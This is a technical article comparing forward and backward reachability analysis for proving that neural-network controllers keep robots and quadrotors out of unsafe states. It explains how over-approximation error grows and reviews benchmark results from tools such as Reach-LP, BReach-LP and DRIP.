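# Whether backward reachability escapes the error growth of forward reachability for neural control loops

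## What forward and backward analysis compute, and where their error comes from

In a neural control loop, a neural network computes the control input for a physical system, such as a ground robot or a quadrotor, from the system's current state. The input moves the system into a new state, and the cycle repeats. Anyone deploying such a loop in a car or an aircraft has to know whether the system can enter an unsafe state, such as a position that overlaps an obstacle. Simulation can find a collision but can't rule one out, because it follows one starting state at a time and there are infinitely many. Reachability analysis can prove that the system can't enter an unsafe state, because it works with whole sets of states and bounds where all the trajectories can go.

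Forward analysis starts from the system's possible initial states and bounds the states it can reach. Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and bounds the states that lead to them. In practice both bounds are too large, and the surplus is called excess. Each step usually starts from the previous step's bound, including its excess, so the excess can grow, and a bound that is tight after two steps may be useless after ten. One view is that backward analysis avoids this growth, at least when the controller steers away from the obstacle. Another is that the excess grows in the backward sets too, and a third is that which direction does worse depends on the system's physics.

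### The loop and its sets

The basic setting has linear physics and time that moves in steps:

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,\pi(x(t)) + c$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state at step $t$, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves without control input, $B$ converts a control input into a change of state, and $c$ is a constant added at each step. The network $\pi$ is the controller. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) observe in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that most backward methods for neural control loops assume linear dynamics of this sort.

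The only nonlinear part of the system is the network $\pi$. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and, except in the last layer, applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ to every entry of the result. We write $f(x)$ for the whole right-hand side above, so one step of the closed loop takes $x$ to $f(x)$.

A safety problem needs an initial set $X_0$ where the system may start, an unsafe set $O$ that it must never enter, and a horizon $T$, the number of steps the guarantee must cover. Some tools also take an operating domain, a region that the user assumes contains every state the system can occupy.

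The forward reachable set $R_t$ contains every state the system can be in after exactly $t$ steps from the initial set. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, define it by a recursion:

$$R_0 = X_0, \qquad R_{t+1} = f(R_t)$$

The system is safe if $R_t \cap O = \emptyset$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$.

Going the other way, the backprojection set $P_{-t}$ contains every state from which the network drives the system into the unsafe set in exactly $t$ steps:

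$$P_0 = O, \qquad P_{-t-1} = \{\,x : A x + B\,\pi(x) + c \in P_{-t}\,\}$$

The system is safe if $P_{-t} \cap X_0 = \emptyset$ for every $t$ from 0 to $T$. Each set covers only one exact number of steps, so the tool has to check all of them or their union.

There is also a cruder backward set, which ignores the network. The one-step backreachable set contains every state from which *some* allowed control would lead into the unsafe set. If $U$ is the set of allowed controls, then

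$$B_{-1} = \{\,x : A x + B u + c \in O \ \text{ for some } u \in U\,\}$$

The backreachable set contains the backprojection set, because the network's output is one of the allowed controls. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, call it a very conservative approximation of the backprojection set, but they still need it because it gives them a region over which they can bound the network. Terminology varies between papers. In the FABRIC work, a "backward reachable set" is a set of states that reach the target under the network's policy, which other papers call a backprojection set.

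### Exact sets give one verdict

Forward and backward analysis would give the same answer if a tool could compute these sets exactly. The forward test fails at step $t$ when some initial state $x_0$ has $f^t(x_0) \in O$, where $f^t$ is $t$ steps of the loop. The backward test fails at step $t$ when some state that $f^t$ sends into $O$ belongs to $X_0$. These conditions are equivalent, whether or not $f$ has an inverse.

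Mitchell, in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, proves a more general version as Proposition 3, which covers systems with an outside input, such as a disturbance, provided the analysis always assumes the worst input. Forward sets, backward sets and the unions of either over time all certify the same systems as safe. Mitchell states the result mainly for continuous and hybrid systems but adds that it holds for discrete ones. The equivalence fails when the input can be chosen to keep the system safe. In that case, only what Mitchell calls the backward reach tube always gives the right answer. The tube is the set of states from which every possible input drives the system into the unsafe set at some time within the horizon. Because that time can differ between inputs, the tube can contain states that are in none of the backward sets for a single fixed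 time, so checking those sets one by one can miss a danger. This problem doesn't arise here, because the trained network fixes the input at every state.

So any advantage of one direction over the other has to come from the approximations. Tools approximate because the exact sets can be computed only for small problems. To prove that a system avoids an obstacle, they use an over-approximation, a computed set that certainly contains the true one. Suppose a tool returns $\bar{P}_{-t} \supseteq P_{-t}$ and finds that $\bar{P}_{-t}$ doesn't intersect the initial set. Then $P_{-t}$ doesn't either, and the proof holds however many extra states $\bar{P}_{-t}$ contains. The same argument applies to forward analysis. If the over-approximation does intersect the set it should avoid, the tool can't certify anything, because the system might be unsafe or the overlap might consist entirely of extra states.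 The extra states can therefore cause false alarms, and enough of them make the tool useless, but they never produce a false proof of safety.

To prove that every initial state reaches a goal, a backward tool needs an under-approximation, a set containing only states that are certain to reach the goal, whereas for an obstacle it needs an over-approximation. Rober and colleagues include a state in the obstacle's set if at least one of the controls that the bounded network might apply leads into the obstacle, but they include a state in the goal's set only if all of those controls lead into the goal. Forward over-approximations work for both purposes, because if the whole over-approximation lies inside the goal, the system must arrive there. From here on, the target is always an obstacle.

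### Excess from bounding the network

Excess has two sources, the bounds on the network and the shape of the computed set. A tool replaces the network $\pi$ with simple upper and lower bounds, usually affine functions (a linear function plus a constant), that hold over a stated region of states. This replacement is called a relaxation, and the region is its relaxation region.

Bounds tend to be looser over larger regions, as a single ReLU shows. If the input $z$ to a neuron lies in $[-1, 1]$, the tightest straight line above the ReLU runs from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and at $z = 0$ it is 0.5 above the true value of zero. On $[-2, 2]$ the corresponding line is 1 above it. If the input lies in $[0, 1]$ or in $[-1, 0]$, the ReLU is itself a straight line there and the bound is exact. In larger regions, more neurons have inputs that can take either sign, and the looseness of one layer's bounds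 widens the range of inputs to the next.

CROWN, the tool that both Everett and colleagues and Rober and colleagues use, combines such lines neuron by neuron into bounds on the whole network:

$$\Phi x + \beta \ \le\ \pi(x) \ \le\ \Psi x + \alpha \qquad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

The standard way to tighten loose bounds is to partition the region into cells and bound the network on each cell separately. In many of the smaller cells, a given neuron's input never changes sign, so bounding that neuron adds no looseness. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) extend partitioning to nonlinear physics and prove that, with the slopes held fixed, bounding the cells separately never gives a looser result than bounding the whole region. But the number of cells can grow quickly with the number of state variables, which limits how finely the region can be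 cut.

Relaxation error compounds from step to step because the relaxation region at each step depends on the set that the tool computed at the previous step. Excess in that set enlarges the region, which loosens the bounds and adds excess to the next set.

### Excess from the shape of the set

Even when the network is known exactly, a tool has to store each set in a form it can handle, usually a box (a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, or its higher-dimensional equivalent). The true sets are rarely boxes. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) repeats a classical example in which every trajectory is known exactly. Points on the segment from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ move upward at speed $x^2$ for one unit of time and end on the parabola $y = x^2$. Any convex set, including a box, that contains the two ends of this arc, $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, also contains the point $(0, 1)$ halfway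 between them. That point differs from every point of the arc by at least 0.618 in at least one coordinate, and a better solver cannot remove this error while the set is stored as a convex shape.

Excess of this kind is tolerable once, but it becomes serious when the tool repeatedly moves the box and encloses the result in a new one, because each new box encloses all the corners that the earlier boxes added. This is the wrapping effect, and Ramon Moore's rotation example shows it without a network or a relaxation. If a square with sides parallel to the axes turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is wider by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and has twice the area. Turning that box by 45 degrees and enclosing it again doubles the area a second time. After eight turns, the true square is back where it began, at its original size, but the box has 256 times the area. In the version in *Covers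 for Initial Value Problem*, the square starts 0.1 wide and the box ends 1.6 wide.

What happens if the square turns the other way? For a turn by an angle $\theta$, the width of the box grows by the factor

$$|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$$

and this has the same value for $\theta$ and $-\theta$. Someone who started from the final square and worked backward in time would get the same eight doublings and the same 256. So there is at least one system in which boxing at every step penalises both directions equally. A rotation is a special case, though, because it neither draws trajectories together nor spreads them apart, and Mitchell's argument that backward analysis suffers more in systems that do draw them together, a property called contraction, needs separate treatment.

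The growth in this example comes from discarding the square's orientation after each turn. The same paper runs a second calculation that keeps track of the orientation and outputs a set of small boxes. The number of boxes is 85 at the start and stays at 85 after each eighth of a revolution. Another way to avoid the growth is to combine all eight turns first, which returns the square to its starting position, and draw a box only once.

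Tools for neural control loops can bound sets step by step or jointly. In step-by-step bounding, which papers call "concrete", the tool computes each set only from the box it found for the adjacent step. In joint-step bounding, which they call "symbolic", it combines the constraints of several steps and looks for extreme states that satisfy all of them. The joint method loses less precision, but its optimisation problem contains a copy of the network and the physics for every step, so it becomes slow to solve as steps are added.

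*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) compares iterating $x \mapsto Ax + b$ with ordinary numbers and with intervals. With ordinary numbers, the iterates converge if the spectral radius of $A$ (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, roughly the long-run growth factor per step) is below 1. With intervals, they may still diverge if the spectral radius of $|A|$ exceeds 1, where $|A|$ is $A$ with every minus sign removed. The minus signs represent cancellations between state variables, which a box misses because it cannot record that two variables move together.

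### Why nobody simply runs the network backward

For systems without a network, forward and backward analysis differ by little more than a change of variables. This is no longer true with a network in the loop, because finding the states that lead into $O$ requires solving for $x$ in an equation where $x$ also appears inside $\pi$. Propagating sets backward through the network layer by layer, the natural approach, fails almost immediately.

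Backward sets become unbounded mainly because of the ReLU. An output of zero could have come from any input $z \le 0$, so a set that includes zero has an unbounded set of possible inputs. Everett and colleagues observe that backward sets then quickly grow to infinity. The leaky ReLU never flattens out, because it keeps a small slope for negative inputs. Switching to such a function doesn't fix the problem, though, because the weight matrices may be singular, meaning that they send many different inputs to one output. *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (2018) shows that the inputs that produce a given output of a single ReLU layer may form a single point, a bounded polytope (a solid with flat faces) or a region of infinite volume. A single point is very unlikely in practice unless someone designs the layer for it.

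Some ReLU networks have an inverse. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) includes a test for whether a whole ReLU network is a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, and many of the learned dynamical systems in the paper pass it without special training. A network that models a dynamical system maps a state to the next state, so it has as many outputs as inputs. But a controller usually has fewer outputs than inputs. One that takes a position and a velocity and returns a single acceleration must give the same output at infinitely many states, however it is trained, so it has no inverse.

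The backprojection set is well defined for any network, even one that can't be inverted, because we can test whether a state $x$ belongs to it by running the loop forward from $x$ and checking where it lands. Rober and colleagues therefore avoid inversion by bounding the network over a region with an ordinary forward tool, then searching that region for states compatible with the bounds. This procedure also accumulates overapproximation error from step to step.

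### The double integrator, and one forward step

Much of the evidence comes from one small benchmark, the double integrator, which models an object on a line that the controller can push:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad c = 0$$

The state is a position $p$ and a velocity $v$, and the control $u$ is an acceleration. Each step lasts one second, so the next position is $p + v + 0.5u$ and the next velocity is $v + u$. Everett and colleagues trained the neural network controller on 2,420 pairs of states and control values from a conventional controller that plans ten steps ahead and keeps $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. The network has two hidden layers of five neurons each. Rober and colleagues later reused it for their backward reachability experiments.

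Suppose the unsafe set is a box one unit wide in both position and velocity. Solving the model's two equations for the earlier state gives a velocity of $v' - u$ and a position of $p' - v' + 0.5u$, where the primes mark the later state. The one-step backreachable set ignores the network and lets $u$ take any value in its allowed range. Its bounding box is three units wide in both position and velocity, so it has nine times the area of the unsafe set.

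Reach-LP, the forward tool of Everett and colleagues, first uses CROWN to compute affine bounds on the network over the current box. For each coordinate of the next state, the upper bound on the control gives the largest next value if the matching entry of $B$ is positive, and the lower bound does if it is negative. Substituting that bound into the equation of motion leaves an affine function of $x$ alone. The tool maximises and minimises this function over the current box, using either a linear program or a formula, to get the sides of the next box.

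The substitution in the middle step greatly affects the error. A cruder tool can first find the range of possible controls and then apply the extremes of that range at every state, even though a real controller outputs only one control at each state. On the double integrator, the version that treats network and physics separately had an error of 654,556 on the paper's measure, against 1,590 for Reach-LP, with almost the same running time. Splitting the initial set into 16 pieces and bounding each separately reduced the error to 34. All three are forward methods applied to the same loop with the same network, so a comparison between forward and backward analysis depends heavily on the choice of forward method.

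Shape still costs something when the relaxation is perfect. Replace the network, for illustration, by the affine rule $u = -0.5p - v$, which CROWN would bound exactly, and ignore the control limits. One step then multiplies the state by

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.75 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

whose spectral radius is 0.5. The determinant is 0.25, so the true set loses three quarters of its area at every step. The sides of the boxes follow $|M|$ instead, and the spectral radius of $|M|$ is exactly 1. A box that starts one unit wide in each direction becomes 1.25 by 0.5, then about 1.19 by 0.63, and settles at 1.2 by 0.6, where it stays for good. Multiplying out eight steps first and boxing once gives a box of roughly 0.004 by 0.008.

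## Why backward analysis can stay tight when the controller avoids the unsafe set

Rober and colleagues argue for backward analysis using cases where the possible trajectories diverge, such as when a robot may pass an obstacle on either side. A forward set represented as a single convex shape must then cover both routes and the space between them, where the obstacle lies. A backward set only has to contain the states that end in the obstacle, and a good controller leaves very few of them. Rober and colleagues also mention a further advantage in the ideal case, where the network always avoids the obstacle. No state then leads into it, so the true backprojection set $P_{-1}$ is empty. The sets for more steps are also empty, because every route into the obstacle passes through $P_{-1}$ one step before the collision. A backward tool that established this could stop after one step, whereas a forward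 tool has to work through the whole horizon.

A slightly weaker property is enough in practice, namely that every state in $P_{-1}$ already lies inside the obstacle. Then only a system that is in collision now can be in collision one step later.

Backward sets also don't depend on where the system starts, so a user can compute them once and then check any initial set, or the system's current state, against them. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a ground vehicle and two obstacles, with estimates of the states from which the vehicle would hit either obstacle within two seconds.

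The advantage of backward analysis depends more on how the controller behaves near the obstacle than on the obstacle's size. The computation starts from the obstacle, which is usually small, but in the experiment used to support backward analysis, the obstacle covers four times the area of the initial set.

### The ground-robot experiment

The robot's state is its position $(p_x, p_y)$ in a plane. The network outputs a velocity, and each one-second step adds the velocity to the position, so $A$ and $B$ are both the identity matrix. A real wheeled robot can't move sideways, but feedback linearisation, a standard technique, removes that restriction in the experiment.

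The network imitates a hand-written rule that steers around an obstacle at the origin. Rober, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, who repeated the experiment with an improved tool, give the rule as

$$u_x = \mathrm{clip}\left(1 + \frac{2p_x}{p_x^2+p_y^2}\right)$$

$$u_y = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{p_y}{p_x^2+p_y^2} + 2\,\mathrm{sign}(p_y)\,\frac{e^{-p_x/2-2}}{(1+e^{-p_x/2-2})^2}\right)$$

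where $\mathrm{clip}$ limits each velocity to the range from $-1$ to $1$. Far from the origin, the robot drives to the right at a speed of about 1. As it approaches the origin from the left, it slows down, and the second equation pushes it away from the horizontal axis, upward if it is above the axis and downward if it is below. The exponential term is largest at $p_x = -4$, where it adds 0.5 to the vertical speed. (The original paper prints the exponent with $+2$ instead of $-2$. That would put the strongest push at $p_x = 4$, on the far side of the obstacle, so it is probably a misprint.)

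The obstacle is the square from $-1$ to $1$ in both directions. Under the exact rule, no robot enters it. By symmetry, we only need to consider robots on or above the axis. A robot higher than 1 moves up, and a robot to the right of the origin moves right at full speed and lands beyond $p_x = 1$. Any other robot is to the left and no higher than the obstacle's top edge. To land in the obstacle, it would have to end the step with $p_x \ge -1$ and $p_y \le 1$, and working through the two equations shows that it can't do both. Even a robot that starts inside the obstacle leaves it in one step. So $P_{-1}$ is empty for this rule, leaving aside the origin, where the formula divides by zero.

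A robot that heads straight for the obstacle along the axis has zero vertical velocity and a horizontal velocity of $1 + 2/p_x$, which falls to zero at $p_x = -2$. The robot slows to a stop one unit short of the obstacle.

A network only approximates the rule, so the tools have to prove safety for the network itself. Rober and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons for 20 epochs on $10^5$ states, which they sampled from the square where both coordinates lie between $-10$ and $10$.

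Reach-LP, the forward tool described above, passes the first test. The initial set is a square spanning $-5.5$ to $-4.5$ horizontally and $0.5$ to $1.5$ vertically. It lies entirely above the horizontal axis, so every trajectory goes over the obstacle. The boxes stay close to the trajectories, and Reach-LP certifies safety for nine steps.

Rober and colleagues then moved the same square down to centre it on the axis, so some robots go over the obstacle and others under it. Under the exact rule, a robot that starts at $(-5, 0.1)$ is at about $(0.13, 4.64)$ after eight steps, and one that starts at $(-5, -0.1)$ is at about $(0.13, -4.64)$. Any convex set that contains both points also contains $(0.13, 0)$, which is close to the middle of the obstacle. A forward tool that keeps each reachable set in a single box therefore has to report a possible collision, even if it bounds the network perfectly.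 Reach-LP did so after 0.5 s of computation.

Rober and colleagues argue that a cut through the initial set would separate the robots by direction only if it followed the network's own dividing line exactly, since any cell that straddles the line contains robots going both ways. The forward test failed even though their tool settings divided the initial set into a four-by-four grid, which includes a cut along the axis. Whether a stronger forward tool would succeed is discussed later.

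BReach-LP, the first version of the backward tool, certified the centred initial set for the same nine steps in 2.35 s. It also used a four-by-four grid, but over the region around the obstacle. HyBReach-LP, the later paper's version, took 2.0 s with 12 cells, which it places where they can tighten the bound most. The backward tools took four to five times as long as Reach-LP, but only they produced a proof.

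This proof depends on how the network behaves near the obstacle. If every velocity between $-1$ and $1$ is allowed, the states that could enter the obstacle in one step form the square from $-2$ to $2$. A tool that ignored the network would add another unit on every side at each step, so by the fourth step its square would extend from $-5$ to $5$ and overlap the initial set. To get through nine steps, the tool has to show that the network doesn't output velocities that lead inward near the obstacle. This means analyzing the network over a fairly small region, whereas Reach-LP has to bound it over boxes that stretch across both routes and everything between them.

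### One step that covers every horizon

Nine steps is an arbitrary horizon, and backward analysis sometimes makes it unnecessary to choose one. Suppose a tool computes a one-step bound $\bar P_{-1}$ from the unsafe set $O$ and finds that

$$\bar P_{-1} \subseteq O$$

Every state that leads into $O$ belongs to $\bar P_{-1}$, so it is already in $O$. A trajectory that starts outside $O$ can therefore never enter it, because the last state before entry would have to be outside $O$ and yet lead into $O$, so one backward step is enough to prove safety for every horizon.

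Rober and colleagues prove this as a corollary of a more general lemma, which also covers bounds that return inside the obstacle only after several steps. If the bound for step $k$ lies inside $O$, then the union of $O$ and the bounds for steps 1 to $k$ contains every backprojection set, however far back. The tool can stop at step $k$ and compare that union with the initial set. Because the result concerns the true sets, a tool that continued might return larger boxes for later steps, but the user could ignore them.

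An intermediate box can replace $O$ in this argument only with step-by-step bounding, because the tool then computes the later box to contain every state that leads into the intermediate one. With joint-step bounding, the later box needs to contain only states that go on to reach the obstacle. It may leave out other states that lead into the intermediate box, so finding the later box inside the intermediate one proves nothing about earlier steps.

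Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, applied the rule to the same ground robot and obstacle, with a network of two hidden layers of ten neurons. They divided the obstacle into four cells and bounded the states that lead into each cell in one step. They then tightened each bound over 15 rounds, each time bounding the closed loop over the smaller region found in the previous round. The convex hull of the four final regions lay inside the obstacle, so the robot can't collide from any start outside the obstacle, however long it drives. The results of 400 simulated runs from random starting states were consistent with this guarantee.

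This result is much stronger than the nine-step proof. It covers every initial set outside the obstacle, including the two earlier ones, without having to bound a long trajectory. The forward version of the stopping rule, in which a forward box falls back inside an earlier one, doesn't help here because the robot keeps driving right and its forward boxes never return.

For other systems, forward methods can also give proofs without a time limit. *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) describes a test of whether a system that starts in a box stays there forever, even under bounded disturbances. The test needs only one evaluation of a function that bounds the motion on the faces of the box. If the box passes, contains the initial set and does not overlap the obstacle, the system is safe. This suits a system that settles near a goal better than one that keeps moving.

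Jouret, Saoud and Olaru (2023), in *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers*, prove obstacle avoidance for all time in a way that resembles the stopping rule. They work in continuous time, where a trajectory can't enter an obstacle without crossing its boundary, so it is enough to show that the velocity never points inward at any boundary point. With ReLU or leaky ReLU neurons, the network is affine on each of a finite number of pieces, so checking the corners of the pieces along the boundary is enough to cover all the points between them. For linear physics, the test passes if and only if no trajectory from outside enters the obstacle. Jouret and colleagues tried it on a robot of the same kind with two obstacles. The check took 28 s with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and 1,263 s with two of 128.

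Jouret and colleagues describe existing reachability methods as limited to discrete time and finite horizons. The claim about finite horizons is too strong, because DRIP's certificate, published a year earlier, has no horizon. The discrete-time limit does apply to the ground-robot proofs. They cover the robot's position once per second, so in principle a robot could cut a corner of the obstacle between two steps.

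The stopping rule also applies to a larger system, a linearised quadrotor whose state is three positions and three velocities. Its dynamics are three copies of the double integrator, one for each direction in space, and the network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons. The quadrotor starts about four units in front of the obstacle and flies towards it at roughly 0.97 units per second. Rober and colleagues used 750 cells and found that the first backward bound already lay inside the unsafe set. They computed the bounds for all six steps of their horizon, but could have stopped after the first.

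Improvements to the tool cut the runtime of this analysis from 3,796 s to 28 s. The stopping rule did not contribute to the speedup. The slowest configuration divides each of the six variables into five intervals, which gives 15,625 cells and is the coarsest uniform grid that proves safety. A faster way of passing the linear programs to the solver cut the time to 2,064 s, and skipping programs that couldn't change the result cut it to 1,365 s. Replacing the uniform grid with cells placed where the bound was loosest cut it to 28 s.

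The quadrotor certificate is weaker than it looks, however, because it only rules out slow collisions. The unsafe set is a box in all six variables, so a state belongs to it only if the quadrotor is in the space that the obstacle occupies *and* each of its velocities is between $-1$ and $1$. The stopping rule on its own therefore doesn't rule out a quadrotor flying through that space at a velocity of 3, although the simulated flights in the paper do miss the obstacle.

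### Controllers that do lead into the obstacle

If some states lead into the obstacle, the backward sets must grow to include them. Rober and colleagues tested this by retraining the ground robot's network with a deliberate fault that drove the robot toward the obstacle from states along the line $p_y = -p_x$. They used the initial set above the axis, which forward analysis had certified with the fault-free controller. The robot now reached the obstacle in six seconds. The fifth and sixth backward sets intersected the initial set, so the tool correctly did not certify safety. When they repeated the test with the later tool, its backward sets also extended to the initial set.

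Some of those states do lead to a collision, so this growth isn't excess in the sense of the previous section. A user can't tell from the size of the computed sets whether their growth is excess, and has to simulate the system from states inside them to find out.

The nonlinear version of the ground robot shows how a fault can arise without anyone putting it there. Here the network outputs a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$, and the robot moves by

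$$p_x \leftarrow p_x + v\cos\theta, \qquad p_y \leftarrow p_y + v\sin\theta$$

The target behaviour is the same as before, converted into speeds and headings. Rober and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons on about a million states between $-6$ and $6$, with more samples near the obstacle. BReach-MILP, their tool for nonlinear physics, encodes the ReLU network exactly with integer variables and bounds only the physics, so loose network bounds can't affect the result.

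The tool certified safety for nine steps from an initial set to the left of the obstacle. The backward sets moved to the right, away from both the obstacle and the initial set, whereas for the linear robot they had stayed near the obstacle. In one-step simulations from states sampled in the first of these sets, some trajectories did hit the obstacle.

The cause was the representation of headings as angles from 0 to $2\pi$, where both ends of the range mean "right". To the right of the obstacle, the robot should drive right. Just above the axis, this is a heading slightly greater than 0, and just below the axis, it is slightly less than $2\pi$. A ReLU network is continuous, so between those two positions its output must pass through every intermediate heading, including $\pi$, which points left, straight back into the obstacle.

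The linear robot avoids this problem because its network outputs velocity components. The values between a small upward velocity and a small downward one include zero, and a robot to the right of the obstacle with zero vertical velocity keeps driving right. When a network outputs a heading instead, the values between two headings on either side of the wraparound include a complete reversal of direction. Both networks imitate the same rule, so whether the true backprojection set is empty can depend on how the designer encodes the output.

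The certificate for the nonlinear robot is still valid, because the dangerous states lie to the right and the robot starts on the left. But this depends on a lucky choice of heading range. Rober and colleagues point out that headings from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ would have moved the fault to the left side of the obstacle. The backward sets would then have extended left into the initial set, and the system would have been unsafe. Forward analysis from the left could have missed the fault, since trajectories that start there never visit the states where it occurs.

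### When the argument applies

The argument requires a controller that avoids the obstacle from every nearby state, including states on the line where it switches between going left and going right. A continuous network can't jump from one command to the other, so it outputs intermediate commands near that line, and these must also avoid the obstacle. If they don't, safety can still be proved, but only if the states that lead to a collision are outside the initial set.

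Such a controller must also be physically possible. The ground robot can always turn away because it can choose a new velocity at every step, regardless of its previous one. A system with momentum often can't turn away in time. For example, suppose a double integrator has its control between $-1$ and $1$, and an obstacle covers positions from $-1$ to $1$ at every velocity. An object at position $-5$ with a velocity of 5 will be within half a unit of the obstacle's centre one second later, whatever the network does. $P_{-1}$ therefore contains states outside the obstacle for *any* controller, so the one-step stopping rule can never apply. The quadrotor also has momentum, and its unsafe set meets the condition partly because it leaves out fast-moving states. Anyone who uses the rule on a vehicle with momentum should check that the unsafe set still includes every state that counts as a collision.

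Even when the true set is empty, the tool must still find a bound that is nearly empty. The methods of Rober and colleagues start from the backreachable set, whose size depends on the control limits and sometimes on the operating domain. These assumptions worked well for the ground robot, whose velocity never exceeds 1 in either direction. Akinwande and colleagues note that tight control bounds are often hard to obtain, and that the backward sets remain very conservative when the bounds are loose or missing. Limits that are too narrow are worse, because a network that exceeded them could drive the robot into the obstacle from a state outside the computed backreachable set.

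Backward analysis can avoid the excess altogether for ReLU networks with linear physics. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) computes the exact one-step backward set, using a set description with binary variables that can represent non-convex shapes. It checks whether the system avoids the obstacle over a finite horizon by solving a mixed-integer linear program, which can become very slow as the number of binary variables grows. Tools that use relaxations and boxes are faster, but they may return a non-empty bound for an empty set. The next backward step then has to start from that bound, unless it lies inside the obstacle.

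## Why backward sets also inflate at every step

The backward boxes stayed close to the obstacle on the ground robot, but on the double integrator they spread away from the unsafe set, and much of that spread is excess. The evidence comes largely from researchers who favor backward analysis. In their first paper, Rober and colleagues write that BReach-LP accumulates excess over the horizon because of the wrapping effect, which also inflates forward boxes. Everett and colleagues, whose DRIP tool later cut the error on the double integrator by a factor of 371, give the same explanation.

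### How BReach-LP takes one step back

BReach-LP starts each step from a target box $\bar P_{-t}$. At first this is the unsafe set, and afterwards it is the box from the previous step. The tool begins by ignoring the network. For each state variable $x_k$, it looks for the smallest and largest earlier value from which some allowed control leads into the target:

$$\min \text{ and } \max\ x_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax + Bu + c \in \bar P_{-t}, \quad u \in U$$

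Solving these linear programs, two for each state variable, gives the sides of a box around the backreachable set. Everett and colleagues had already used the backreachable set as a relaxation region, but to compute under-approximations.

The box is much larger than it needs to be. It includes states that can enter the target only under a control the network would never choose, and its corners include states that cannot enter the target under any allowed control. For the one-unit-wide unsafe set we used earlier, the box has an area of 9, but the backreachable set inside it is a slanted hexagon with an area of 4. The extra area worsens the result only indirectly, because the network bounds in the next stage have to hold over the whole box.

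The tool then cuts the box into cells, runs CROWN on each cell to bound the network, and solves two more linear programs per state variable in every cell:

$$\min \text{ and } \max\ x_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax + Bu + c \in \bar P_{-t}, \quad \Phi x + \beta \le u \le \Psi x + \alpha, \quad x \in \text{cell}$$

With $n$ state variables, $r$ cells and $T$ steps, this stage takes $2nrT$ programs, or 576 for the nine-step proof on the ground robot. Relaxation also adds excess at this stage, because each program allows any control between the two bounds while the network outputs only one.

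Even a small gap between the bounds matters. Suppose that on the double integrator the bounds are two constants that differ by $g$. If the target box has widths $w_p$ in position and $w_v$ in velocity, the box one step earlier has widths

$$w_p + w_v + \tfrac{1}{2}g \qquad \text{and} \qquad w_v + g$$

With $g = 0$, a box that starts one unit wide in each direction measures 6 by 1 after five steps. With $g = 0.2$, a tenth of the control range, it measures 8.5 by 2, almost three times the area. The gap is constant in this example, but in BReach-LP it tends to widen because each larger target gives a larger relaxation region.

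Finally, BReach-LP encloses the results from all the cells in a single box, which becomes the target for the next step. From then on, the tool treats the corners of that box as if they led to the unsafe set.

This last stage causes growth even when the network bounds are exact. To see it on its own, replace the network with the rule $u = -p - 0.5v$, which pulls the object toward zero like a spring, and ignore the control limits. One step of the loop then multiplies the state by

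$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 & 0.75 \\ -1 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

and three steps multiply it by $-1$. Let the unsafe set be the square where $p$ and $v$ both lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The states that reach it in exactly three steps are the mirror images of the unsafe states, so they form the same square. If we draw a new box after every step, though, the boxes measure 1.25 by 1.5, then 1.75 by 2, then 2.375 by 2.75. The third has 6.5 times the area of the square.

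One surplus state, $(1.1875, 0.375)$, is on the edge of the third box because it moves to $(0.875, -1)$, a corner of the second box. But from that corner the system goes to $(-0.3125, -1.375)$, which is outside the first box, and then to $(-1.1875, -0.375)$, which is outside the unsafe set. The third step of the calculation only tests whether a state can get into the second box, so it cannot exclude this one.

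### The measured error

Rober and colleagues measured the excess on the double integrator by comparing areas. Their later paper gives the formula as

$$\text{error} = \frac{A_{\text{computed}} - A_{\text{tightest}}}{A_{\text{tightest}}}$$

where $A_{\text{tightest}}$ is the area of the smallest box around the true backprojection set, which they estimated by simulation. (The first paper prints the numerator the other way round, which would make every error negative.) The best possible box has an error of 0, and an error of 24.5 means that the computed box has 25.5 times the area of the best one.

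The formula doesn't count the extra space inside the tightest box around the true set, which can be large if the set is long and slanted. Because that space comes from drawing a box once, at the end, excluding it makes the formula a good measure of growth from step to step.

In the first paper, BReach-LP took 1.35 s to compute and had a final error of 21.96. A refined version, ReBReach-LP, took 3.38 s, two and a half times as long, and reduced the final error by 88%, to 2.74. In the later paper, Rober and colleagues repeated the comparison and added HyBReach-LP, which combines the two. They also sped up all three tools by handling the linear programs more efficiently, as they did for the quadrotor.

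| Tool | Final error | Area relative to the tightest box | Original runtime | Runtime after the speedups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 25.5 | 1.54 s | 0.86 s |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 5.68 | 2.24 s | 0.84 s |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.97 | 3.41 s | 1.43 s |

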